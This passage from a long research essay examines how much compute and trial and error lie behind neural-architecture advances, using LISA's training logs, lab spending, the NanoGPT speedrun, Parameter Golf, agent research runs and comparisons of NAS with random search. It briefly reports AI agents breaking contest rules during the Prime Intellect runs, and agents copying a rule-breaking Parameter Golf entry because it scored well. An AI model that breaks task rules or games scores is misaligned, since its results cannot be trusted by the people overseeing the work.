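Few researchers publish a full record of their failed runs. One exception is *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), which examines the logs of every training job behind LISA, a transformer-based model that analyses sentence structure. Strubell had led the work on LISA, which won a best paper award in 2018. Over 172 days, the team ran 4,789 jobs in 123 small grid searches, each trying combinations of a few settings. The shortest job crashed after three minutes, and the longest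 ran for nine days.

| Work on LISA | GPU-hours | Cost of renting the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Training one model | 120 | $52–$175 |
| Tuning it for a new dataset (24 jobs) | 2,880 | $1,238–$4,205 |
| Everything | 239,942 | $103,000–$350,000 |

The project used 2,000 times as much chip time as one training run. OpenAI estimates that training the transformer took 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which appears to cover one large model. If the transformer's inventors also used 2,000 times as much compute in total as in the final training run, they used about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, almost six times as much as the NAS run. This corresponds to an $m$ of 385 before counting anyone else's projects.

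LISA is one project and may not be typical. Its models took little compute to train, which makes it easier to run thousands of jobs, and many of the jobs probably tuned settings without testing a new architecture. But an $m$ of 67 would be enough to match the NAS run, so even if LISA's ratio is five times too high for the transformer, the human search would still have used more compute.

The NAS run should get a multiplier too, because it presumably also followed failed attempts. Its multiplier is probably much smaller, since nobody could have repeated a month on 800 chips 2,000 times. Finding the transformer probably took at least as much compute as the NAS run, but one measured project is weak support for any particular ratio.

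The Evolved Transformer allows a closer comparison, because its automated search also began with the transformer and worked on translation. The search ran for 979 million training steps, which Strubell and colleagues estimated would cost $44,000 to $147,000 on Google's AI chips, less than half the cost of the LISA project. For ordinary graphics chips, they estimated a much higher cost and carbon dioxide emissions of 626,155 pounds. The estimates for graphics chips are probably too high, because they use the training time of the big transformer, while the estimate for Google's chips uses that of a smaller model.

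The Evolved Transformer improved the best translation score by only 0.1 BLEU, and in the 2021 retest it predicted text slightly worse than the original Transformer.

### What laboratories spend now

Companies now do much of the search in private, but their accounts give some idea of its size. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of training released models with total spending on research compute:

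| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Total research spending was therefore about 4 to 10 times the cost of the final runs. The shares are uncertain, especially for MiniMax, where one video model accounts for about 40% of the estimated training cost.

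Only part of the remainder went on looking for better designs. The rest paid for things like generating artificial training data and developing models the companies never released. Epoch AI, the research group behind these estimates, also includes "derisking runs", which prepare for the final training. The figures are in dollars, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the ratio in FLOP is probably lower.

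Still, the remainder is enormous compared with the published record. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about modern chips and rental prices, repeating all the reported experiments behind Barnett's 36 innovations would cost roughly $2 million to $8 million. In 2024 alone, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute other than final runs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though the $50 billion presumably includes the cost of serving users.

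If companies learn from each other's searches, those behind the leaders should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu reasonably conclude that three companies are too few to settle it.

There is no good count of the people involved. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs startups new data show* (2026) reports that research and engineering hiring across the sector has grown 23% a year since 2022, and that OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown about 97% a year. These growth rates include engineers who don't work on architecture, and they are little help in estimating the number of students and academics behind the phrase "grad student descent".

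Even with a good count, it would be hard to convert researchers' time into compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI companies can substitute one for the other. Zero means that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, and a value well above 1 means that companies can easily replace one with the other. The estimate is 2.58 for research compute as a whole, which implies that a large community could make up for a lack of compute by thinking harder. But if what matters is the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, the estimate is −0.10, indistinguishable from zero, and extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more large experiments. Which estimate is right depends partly on whether small experiments can identify the designs that work best at large scale.

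### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare changes by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 4.

The gain from a new method can depend on the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function $f(C)$ such that the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ performs as well as the old one with compute $C$. The figures below are from the paper's 2026 revision unless stated otherwise.

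They compared the transformer with the LSTM, the recurrent network that dominated language modelling before it. An LSTM reads text in order and updates a memory at each step. For each design, they trained models of different sizes and fitted a curve to the best results:

$$L-1.9=A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the model's error in predicting text, and 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. A larger $\alpha$ means extra compute reduces the error faster. The fitted $\alpha$ was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer.

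Setting the two errors equal gives the gain from switching:

$$f(C)=\left(\frac{A_{\text{LSTM}}}{A_{\text{trans}}}\right)^{1/\alpha_{\text{trans}}}C^{\,1-\alpha_{\text{LSTM}}/\alpha_{\text{trans}}}$$

With the two fitted values of $\alpha$, the power of $C$ is about 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles whenever the LSTM's compute increases tenfold. If the two values were equal, the power would be zero and the gain would be constant. In the experiments, the gain rose from 7.9 at a fairly high error to 29 at a lower one.

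### Two changes with most of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and added estimates for other changes. Because gains multiply, the researchers measured each change's share on a logarithmic scale, where two tenfold gains each contribute half of a hundredfold gain.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
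|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| "Kaplan" to "Chinchilla" scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total, and both are worth more at larger scale.

The second was a correction of the field's own mistake rather than a change of architecture. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers on how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. The 2022 "Chinchilla" paper showed that they had recommended too little text, partly because they had drawn their conclusions from small models. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this part of the gain by assuming that developers had followed both papers' recommendations, but they don't know how many did.

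The smaller changes did much less. Gundlach and colleagues tested them one at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million weights. Moving normalisation from after each part of the block to before it gave a gain of 1.87, and replacing sine waves with RoPE gave 1.44. SwiGLU gave 1.17 compared with GELU, and RMSNorm gave 1.09 compared with LayerNorm. Different schedules for training step size changed the result by less than 5%.

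These gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate results for activation, normalisation, position encoding and training schedule predicts an efficiency gain of 3.55 times, but a transformer with all four changes was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with none. Another interpretation of the same experiments puts the combined gain at 2.7 times. Including the switch from the LSTM, the combined gain at this small scale was 7.9 times, against a predicted 21.7.

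Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation, which removes one component from a design, to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T did because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much the modern engine contributed. Ablations have the same problem if the rest of the design depends on the component removed. Multiplying the gains from published ablations will then make the field's progress look larger than it was.

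Barnett suggested comparing what innovations cost with how useful they were. Combining the two sets of estimates gives a first attempt:

| Change | FLOP for the paper's experiments | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 352× (extrapolated to 2023) |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 1.05 × 10²³ | 3.7× (calculated for 2023) |
| RoPE | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.44× (small model) |
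| SwiGLU | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.17× (small model) |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.09× (small model) |

The set of experiments that used the least compute produced by far the largest gain. Five changes are too few to establish a pattern, but they don't suggest that the community finds improvements in proportion to the compute it uses.

### How much rests on small models

The experiments used transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. The largest LSTM needed about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extrapolates the LSTM curve to roughly 100,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also criticized the extrapolation in the paper's first version, which went to about 10²³ FLOP and found a total gain of over 20,000-fold.

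The total is very sensitive to the difference between the two values of $\alpha$. When Gundlach and colleagues changed this difference by 25% in either direction and kept the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they didn't fix any measured point, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The second test is too harsh because it allows curves that contradict the experiments, but even the first leaves the total uncertain by a factor of more than 70.

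The share due to the two large changes depends less on the estimate of the total gain. If the total were a factor of 485 and the small changes still contributed a factor of 2.6, the two large changes would account for about 85% of the logarithmic gain. The conclusion that a few changes account for most of the gain is therefore much better supported than the figure of 3,360.

It assumes that the small changes stay small in large models. The transformer without the post-2017 changes had an $\alpha$ of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, which supports the assumption over the range tested. Mixture-of-experts, the design family that includes DeepSeekMoE, may be an exception. Gundlach and colleagues gave it a constant gain of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found gains of 7 and 20, increasing with compute. Gains that large would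 make mixture-of-experts a third large change and leave progress just as concentrated.

A more serious worry is that researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time learning to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the step size separately for each design, but they acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. They also extrapolated from small models, and Kaplan and colleagues went wrong by extrapolating from models that were too small.

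### Many small steps or a few large ones

These results are evidence against a common picture of AI research as a search in which small improvements by thousands of researchers add up. If they are roughly right, one change from 2017 accounts for most of the gain in efficiency, and much of what looked like a steady stream of later discoveries came from using that change with more compute. The efficiency of successive mixture-of-experts transformers grows about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but, with the constant gain of 2, doesn't grow at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

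A search can fail thousands of times for each large success, so a single large gain from replacing the LSTM with the transformer is compatible with the research community being a search. The 2017 transformer also combined attention, residual connections and layer normalisation, which different groups had already introduced, and comparing it with a plain LSTM credits it with the gains from all of them. Adding these parts one at a time might have shown several medium-sized improvements.

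Compute-equivalent gain also misses some benefits of small changes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, argue that changes to models mainly made it possible to use more compute, by preventing training from breaking down or running out of memory. Changing where normalisation is applied may save little compute in a small model but determine whether a very large one can be trained.

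Patel and Han's own experiments nevertheless suggest that architecture was not the main source of efficiency after 2019. They trained models using each year's public designs and each year's public text collections, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. From 2019 to 2025, better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and better models, including better training methods, improved it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains overlapped, so together they came to a factor of about 15 instead of 44, the product of the two. Patel and Han caution that careful data selection may matter less for large models, and that some changes to models only help at a larger scale than they tested.

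If the most valuable changes look modest in small models, small-scale ablations are a poor way to find them. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some designs do worse than the standard one at small scale but better at large scale. Researchers who test their ideas on small models would discard such designs. More compute makes them easier to spot. As Forethought points out, even a badly implemented transformer would obviously beat an LSTM with the compute available in 2026. Laboratories with the largest budgets would then have an advantage in finding these changes as well as in using them.

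## Two public contests where the search can be watched

Most failed experiments leave no public record, so estimates of the resources the community's search uses depend on guesses about unreported runs. Two contests make more of the search visible. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. In Parameter Golf, which OpenAI ran in spring 2026, they competed to train the best model that could fit in a very small file. Both have a fixed goal, a common score and public code. AI agents have also worked on both, sometimes with a log of every trial.

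### The NanoGPT speedrun

Entrants train a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The clock stops when the model's loss, its average error in predicting held-out web text, falls to 3.28. Entrants can change the architecture, the training method or the software. They publish their code with each record, so the next entrant can start from it.

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold gain. In April, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, went through the records with help from an AI coding agent and classified where each idea came from:

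| Origin | Meaning | Example | Gain | Approximate share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | Comes directly from a paper or software library | A faster version of FlashAttention | 6.7× | 55% |
| Adapted | Changes existing work significantly | Skip connections in the pattern of U-Net, an image network | 3.0× | 32% |
| Invented | Originated in the contest | Muon, a training method | 1.6× | 14% |

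The first 20 records, up to January 2025, cut the time to about 3 minutes, and only one used an invention. Entrants mostly brought in improvements from elsewhere, such as RoPE. Record 12 gained 30% essentially by switching to a newly released software library for attention. A third of the 57 later records used inventions, but together those 57 made training only about twice as fast. Entrants began by collecting the results of a much larger search, and the contest's history leaves out the resources other researchers used to produce those results.

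Four records from late 2025 and early 2026 credit an AI agent alongside a person. One of the agents, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but recent human contributions were not very different. METR didn't know how much people had guided the agents or how many attempts had failed.

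In a July follow-up, METR (2026) found that no record between early 2025 and April 2026 had cut the time by more than 8%. In October, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, far more than the earlier gains would have suggested. It did this by giving the model hints from n-grams, short sequences of text that help predict what comes next. This sixfold speedup from a single entry brought the total since 2024 to about 400-fold.

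### How Muon left the contest

Muon, which set record 3, was the only invention among the first 20 records. It is an optimizer, the rule that turns the error signal into changes to the weights. Although it is not an architecture, it is the clearest case of a contest result later used in large models.

An ordinary update to a weight matrix can be strong in a few directions and weak in all the others. Muon makes the strengths nearly equal. It divides the update by its overall size to get a matrix $X_0$, then repeats

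$$X_{k+1}=aX_k+b\,(X_kX_k^{T})X_k+c\,(X_kX_k^{T})^2X_k$$

This leaves the directions unchanged and changes each strength $x$ to $ax+bx^3+cx^5$. With $a=2$, $b=-1.5$ and $c=0.5$, a strength of 1 stays at 1, while a strength of 0.1 becomes 0.20, 0.39, 0.69, 0.97 and 1.00 over five successive steps. The procedure, a Newton–Schulz iteration, needs only matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do very quickly.

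After Muon passed a test in the contest that took little compute, other researchers tried it at larger scale. By mid-2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) could cite two studies that found benefits for much larger models. Moonshot and Z.ai also used Muon to train their large language models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

Researchers have also developed many variants of Muon, including NorMuon, MuonEq and Contra-Muon, along with a more accurate way of equalising the strengths, called Polar Express. The claim that the community is searching depends on this kind of inheritance, where each variant starts from a method that had already beaten its rivals.

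One success doesn't show that contest results usually transfer. METR warns that training a model with 124 million weights probably differs a lot from training one with over 100 billion. The history of efficiency gains suggests that the changes that matter most may be those whose benefits grow with scale. Many speedrun records also depend on details of this one task, such as when to lengthen the span of text that attention covers.

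### Failed attempts behind the human records

METR's other main caution is that the contest history contains only the ideas that worked. For the July follow-up, METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the first 82 records between them, and asked about six of those records in detail. The six took about 142 hours and cut the training time by 9.8% in total. Both contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

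Some records took much more searching than others. Record 43 was a one-line change taken from an existing paper, and its contributor confirmed it in about two attempts. For record 34, the contributor spent about 20 hours looking at the model's behaviour before finding a promising hypothesis. Record 58 came from a list of about 30 ideas, which the contributor worked through over three days. Most failed, but one, a new form of attention that pairs up heads, made training 3.1% faster.

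Even these figures leave out some of the work. One contributor estimated spending another 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this would add about 28 hours to each, more than the 24-hour average the two reported for the six records.

The blog post *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, May 2026) gives a rare list of failed attempts. Three students tried a couple of dozen changes and found one that beat the record, by 0.6 seconds out of about 82. They tested most of the more promising ones with eight training runs each to separate real gains from noise.

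The successful change came from a published idea called exclusive self-attention. A position's attention output includes some of its own value vector, which largely repeats information that the residual connection already carries. The students removed a share of this component:

$$y\leftarrow y-\tanh(\alpha)\,\langle y,\hat v\rangle\,\hat v$$

Here $y$ is the attention output, $\hat v$ is the position's own value vector scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns. The first version always removed the whole component, and every run narrowly missed the target loss. When $\alpha$ was learned and the method was applied to more layers, the model reached the target in 30 fewer steps.

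djdumpling has a convincing explanation for why so many other changes failed. A replacement for an existing part has to beat something that people have tuned for months, while an addition only has to be better than nothing. Five of the changes also lost their gains because they forced the software to recompile or use slower code. The contest's code had become a local optimum, and the students got out of it by adding something cheap. A good replacement that needed months of tuning would have been much harder to find this way.

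### Agents on the optimizer track

The company Prime Intellect ran agents on a separate speedrun track, which fixes the architecture and data. Entrants can change only the optimizer, training schedule, starting weights and related settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach a loss of 3.28, however long each step takes. These experiments therefore show how agents search for training methods and are only indirect evidence about architectures.

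In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.5 worked on the speedrun for about two weeks in May. Three months later, the company's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested many more models without internet access.

| | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 2 agents, about 10,000 training runs | 18 models, 153 agent runs |
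| Budget | About 14,000 chip-hours in total | Eight H200 chips per agent run, for up to nearly nine days |
| Access to others' work | Public code and papers | None during the run |
| Starting point | 3,500 steps (best public record 3,225) | 3,290 steps |
| Best agent result | 2,930 steps | 2,726 steps |
| Human record | 2,990 steps | 2,600 steps |

The agents in the May experiment beat the human record, but they relied heavily on human work. The best recipe used Contra-Muon, which a human contributor had published during the contest. The agent found it only because Prime Intellect restarted it after it had stopped working, and it then checked the latest public submissions. The agents were also good at tuning and combining changes to the learning rate (the size of each training step), the starting weights and the way the optimizer rescales updates. When Prime Intellect required every idea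 to be new in a separate session, neither agent improved on the baseline.

The agents weren't fully autonomous either. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or fixated on one method. In its first session, Claude Code sat idle for about 22 hours after deciding it had finished. Codex rarely stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

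In August, Anthropic's Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. Opus 5 came second with 54%, and the lowest-scoring model to set a record closed 7%. The winning changes were again to the optimizer and schedule, including limiting the size of weights and updates, keeping the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training.

Most models found similar ideas, so Prime Intellect attributes the differences between them mainly to how they ran and interpreted experiments. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad run or a crash caused by their own bug. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and returned to rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that worsened results separately but improved them together. A search that tries one change at a time and keeps only immediate gains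 can't find such pairs.

The exact ranking is uncertain. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising after about a day. At that point, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps. Such variation is unlikely to explain Fable 5's final lead of 194 steps over Opus 5, although Fable 5 also ran about three times as long.

A model without internet access can still draw on its training data. When METR started Opus 4.7 from an old speedrun record, the model openly applied improvements from later records. Prime Intellect concluded that none of the August runs produced a fundamentally new method.

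### Trials per improvement

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, kept a useful record of failures. Their ten agents started from a good public entry to Parameter Golf and submitted 900 trials, none of them chosen by people. Each agent had a speciality, such as architecture or data compression, and read a shared log of earlier results before proposing the next change. Thirty-six trials, or one in 25, improved on the best result so far.

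*Prime Agent* (2026) also reports that, in one case on the optimizer track, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ran about 90 screening experiments and set 19 confirmed records of its own. The human counts come from the two speedrun entries that took about two dozen or more ideas.

| Who searched | Contest | Trials | Improvements | Trials per improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of record 58 | Speedrun | About 30 ideas | 1 | About 30 |
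| djdumpling and two classmates | Speedrun | A couple of dozen changes | 1 | About 24 |
| Ning and colleagues' agents, first 200 trials | Parameter Golf | 200 | 16 | 12.5 |
| The same agents, next 700 trials | Parameter Golf | 700 | 20 | 35 |
| Kimi K3 | Optimizer track | About 90 screening runs | 19 | About 5 |

People and agents both discarded most of what they tried, and their success rates look surprisingly similar. But the table probably overstates the human rate, since it includes only people who succeeded. One human "idea" may also cover many training runs, while each trial in the agents' log is a single submission. The agents only had to beat their own previous best, and Kimi K3 started from a recipe well short of the human record, where improvements are easier to find.

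The improvements also differ in size. On the main speedrun, METR had GPT-5.5 start from record 78 with 32 chips. It produced about 650 variants, and after checking the result, METR put the total speedup at about 1%. The person who set record 58 needed about 10 ideas for each 1%. This comparison exaggerates the human advantage, because METR's setup encouraged many runs and record 58 was unusually successful. Still, the agent relied much more on small variations. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models.

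Ning and colleagues also used the log to test how much agents gain from reading earlier results. Agents with the shared log found 16 improvements in the first 200 trials and lowered the error by 0.73%, while agents without it found 3 and lowered the error by 0.33%. Each condition was run only once, so the exact ratio means little, but the difference is large. The result suggests that a research community searches much less efficiently when it leaves its failures unpublished.

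### Parameter Golf

In Parameter Golf, the model and its training code had to fit in 16 megabytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100 chips. The score was the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions, so lower was better. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people made over 2,000 submissions, and the vast majority of submitters mentioned using coding agents.

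*Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analysed the whole public history, from 18 March to 30 April. The best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058. About 0.10 of this improvement came in the first five days, 0.06 in the next 30, and less than 0.01 in the last eight. Some of the early improvement didn't come from a better model. For example, the original scoring method cut the test text into separate blocks, so the model had little context at the start of each one. Giving it more of the preceding text lowered the score by 0.032.

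Good ideas spread within days. Entrants soon settled on a common set of techniques, and at least 968 submissions stored each weight in six bits, which left room for a larger model. Many submissions were small changes to the current leading entries. But when an entry broke the rules and got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied its method too and developed it further. At times OpenAI received hundreds of submissions a day, too many to check by hand, so it built an AI system to flag suspicious ones for people to review.

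This is good evidence that scores drove adoption, as the search claim requires, and it also shows the risk of relying on scores. The agents' selection worked as intended, but it favored high leaderboard scores, so an invalid method could spread until someone checked how it had produced its score.

Wide adoption doesn't show that a technique works, either. Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared the average scores of entries with and without each technique. Across all 1,430 entries with usable scores, those that used GPTQ, a compression method, scored 0.155 better on average. Among the 429 best entries, those with GPTQ scored slightly worse. GPTQ had become common in strong entries, so the comparison across all entries was mostly between late entries and early ones. This doesn't prove that GPTQ was useless, because few strong entries lacked it and nobody reran them changing only whether they used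 GPTQ.

Almost every other technique's apparent benefit shrank in the same way. The clear exception was n-gram backoff, which mixes the network's predictions with those from counts of short sequences. It still appeared to be worth 0.080 among the best entries, yet only 5% of them used it, partly because it became prominent only in the last eight days. The basic method dates from 1987, long before the transformer, and six months after the contest a related idea gave Brunborg the sixfold gain in the speedrun. In both contests, entrants spent a long time refining the network before they got much out of an old technique outside it. People who copy the current leader can all miss the same thing, like the simulated followers who circled on each other's trails.

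### What a fixed goal makes easier

The contests meet all five conditions for a search. There are many candidates for the same job, entrants keep producing new ones, they are all scored on a common test, the scores influence which ones survive, and new entries build on the survivors. But the organisers largely created these conditions by supplying the test and publishing the code. The contests therefore show that a group of researchers can work as a search, but not that the whole field does.

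The contests also don't support the idea that thousands of people contribute about equally. According to METR, ten of the speedrun's 38 contributors up to April 2026 account for 90% of the gain. Openness matters because nobody knows in advance who those ten will be. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* is by a hobbyist who came up with most of the improvements it describes. The hobbyist had been looking at language models for only six months, outside working hours, and recommends testing many ideas quickly over trying to predict which will work.

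That advice suits a contest where a test takes minutes and anyone can measure the noise. It would be far too expensive for a laboratory that may have to spend millions of dollars on training to find out whether a method helps a frontier model. In open research, someone also has to choose a worthwhile question and decide what would count as an answer, which the contest organisers did before the first entrant or agent started.

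*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) similarly distinguishes tasks with an automatic score, including the speedrun, from research that people have to judge. Agents have done much worse at research that people judge. A September survey, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), describes a six-day test in which an agent using Opus 4.8 started from the same point as two human teams working on open problems. The agent completed a lot of engineering and wrote two papers, but neither paper made substantive progress, and experts rejected both.

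That is only two papers, by a model that newer ones have overtaken. In the August speedrun experiment, Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap to the human record, less than half of what Fable 5 closed. Fable 5 may not also do better on open problems, because a model can get much better at running experiments without getting better at choosing what to study. Prime Intellect couldn't tell whether the lack of new ideas in its runs came from the models or from the contest, which rewards small, reliable gains now but not ideas that might help later.

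## Whether the contrast between human and automated design holds up

In the speedrun and Parameter Golf, people and agents worked in much the same way. They changed the best entry so far, tested the change and usually discarded it. If architectures outside the contests arise this way too, it is unclear what people learn from the label "human-designed". Under the strong version of the search claim, they learn little, because human and automated design differ only in degree.

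The argument for this has two premises:

1. Human designs come out of a search.
2. Automated searches take place in spaces that people built from earlier human designs.

If human design is itself a search, and people do some of the steps in automated design, then the two differ only in who does which steps.

The first premise is partly supported. Trial and error contributed to nearly every change in the transformer block, and scores clearly influenced adoption in the contests, but there is weaker evidence that performance drives adoption across the whole field. The premise also has to refer to a search that meets the five conditions, not just to trial and error.

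### Random search in a space people built

One way to check the second premise is to keep the same search space but replace the search strategy with random choice. If random choice does about as well, the people who designed the search space deserve much of the credit.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, ran this check against two leading NAS methods, ENAS and DARTS. One task was to design a recurrent cell, the repeated unit of a network that reads text in order, and test it on a small standard collection of English text. Each of the cell's eight nodes takes its input from one earlier node or from the cell's own input, and applies one of four simple functions, so there are $8!\times 4^8$, or about 2.6 billion, possible cells.

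Their simplest method draws cells at random, trains each one briefly, gives the best quarter four times as much training, and repeats. It tried more than 300 cells with about as much compute as DARTS used. A second method trains one set of weights shared by all cells, and at each step updates only the weights used by one randomly drawn cell. It then scores 2,000 random cells with these weights and retrains the best from scratch.

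| Source of the network | Test perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| People (an LSTM with a mixture of softmaxes) | 54.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 (56.5 in a second run) |
| DARTS | 55.7 (55.9 in Li and Talwalkar's rerun) |
| ENAS | 56.3 (58.6 when DARTS's inventors retrained its cell) |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 |
| Random search as DARTS's inventors had run it | 59.4 |

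Random search had looked much worse in earlier papers partly because it got so few attempts. The DARTS paper tried eight random cells on this task, and the ENAS paper tried one. On the small images of CIFAR-10, random search with early stopping had an error of 2.85%, compared with 2.89% for ENAS.

The best of $n$ random draws falls, on average, in the top $1/(n+1)$ of the space. If the best of 300 random cells is about as good as the one ENAS found, then roughly one cell in 300, or about nine million cells, is that good, and a search strategy doesn't have to be sophisticated to find one.

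DARTS beat the simplest random method, but by less than the difference between two runs of the other random method, so the exact order is uncertain. Li and Talwalkar also found that none of 12 recent NAS papers from the main conferences provided everything needed to reproduce the results exactly. Biderman and Scheirer (2020), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research*, list NAS among the areas with such problems and warn that researchers who skip significance tests may not notice when a method fails to beat a trivial alternative.

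Random search still involves selection, since it keeps the best of hundreds of candidates. Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019) dropped this selection in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*. Their best rule for generating networks places 32 nodes in a ring, links each to its four nearest neighbours, and then gives each link a 75% chance of moving to a random node. Every node performs the same type of convolution. Five networks generated this way averaged 74.7% accuracy on ImageNet, with none discarded. Among networks using a similar amount of computation, the best NASNet scored 74.0%, DARTS 73.1%, and the best AmoebaNet 75.7%. The human-designed ShuffleNet v2 scored 74.9%.

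Networks generated by the same rule varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points for most rules, but the averages of different rules differed by up to about 3 points. The choice of rule therefore mattered much more than the choice of network generated by it. Xie and colleagues concluded that NAS had not automated machine learning, because human effort had only moved from designing networks to designing the rules that generate them. They found the settings for their own rules by trial and error.

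Another possible explanation is that most sensible wirings work for image networks. The rules came from general graph theory, so they contain little knowledge about vision. But Xie and colleagues had already fixed the type of convolution, the normalisation, and the way the network shrinks the image in stages, all of which came from earlier human designs. Under either explanation, the automated search strategies of the time added little to what people had built into the search space.

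### What early NAS could not do

The space of 2.6 billion recurrent cells contains no transformer. Uszkoreit had already proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention when the ENAS and DARTS experiments, and later Li and Talwalkar's comparison, searched for better recurrent cells. These programs could not have reached a design without recurrence however long they ran, whereas people can leave a search space when they suspect that something better lies outside it.

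Human researchers can also change the goal. Multi-query attention made the decoder much faster but slightly lowered the translation score, so a program maximising that score would have rejected it. Shazeer kept it because he decided that the speed was worth a small loss of quality.

People also use explanations to avoid trials. Suppose a fraction $p$ of candidates work and an explanation correctly rules out a fraction $r$ of the rest. The chance that a remaining candidate works is then

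$$p'=\frac{p}{p+(1-r)(1-p)}$$

If one candidate in 1,000 works and an explanation rules out 90% of the failures, the expected number of trials falls from 1,000 to about 101. Su's requirement that attention scores depend only on distance similarly narrowed the choice of position encodings. Zoph and Le's controller learned which choices tended to go with high rewards, which also saves trials, but it could not rule out a whole class of designs by argument. A wrong explanation, however, may rule out the only candidates that work.

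The research community tests designs on many tasks and in many codebases, while an early NAS program usually optimised one score on one dataset. This difference is the most likely reason the Evolved Transformer's gains didn't carry over.

A defender of the strong version can reply that the people running NAS did all of this. Zoph and Le allowed pooling layers and widened their network after the search, and the NASNet team moved its cells from small images to ImageNet. This is a good reply about NAS projects, which were partly human, but it concedes that the software itself could not do these things. People who contrast human and automated design usually have that difference in mind.

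Language models can write explanations, so this part of the difference might already have disappeared. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, tested whether explanations help. The task was to write a program that finds short patterns in DNA where proteins bind. An agent had to state a hypothesis, predict the result as a number, write the code, run the test and reconcile the outcome with its prediction. Smith removed parts of this procedure in ten variants and compared them with repeatedly sampling programs from the same model. Seven of the ten failed to beat sampling. The full procedure did worse than sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best variant gave the model only the problem, the interface and its last attempt.

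Smith concludes that research by agents consists of sampling, selecting and remixing what the model learned in training. That conclusion is too broad to draw from one task on which candidates are easy to test. A model trained on the relevant science may also propose sensible candidates without writing down its reasons, so unwritten explanations may still guide its search. But the result is a reason not to treat an agent's written hypotheses as evidence that it searches the way a good scientist does.

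### Clune's two paths

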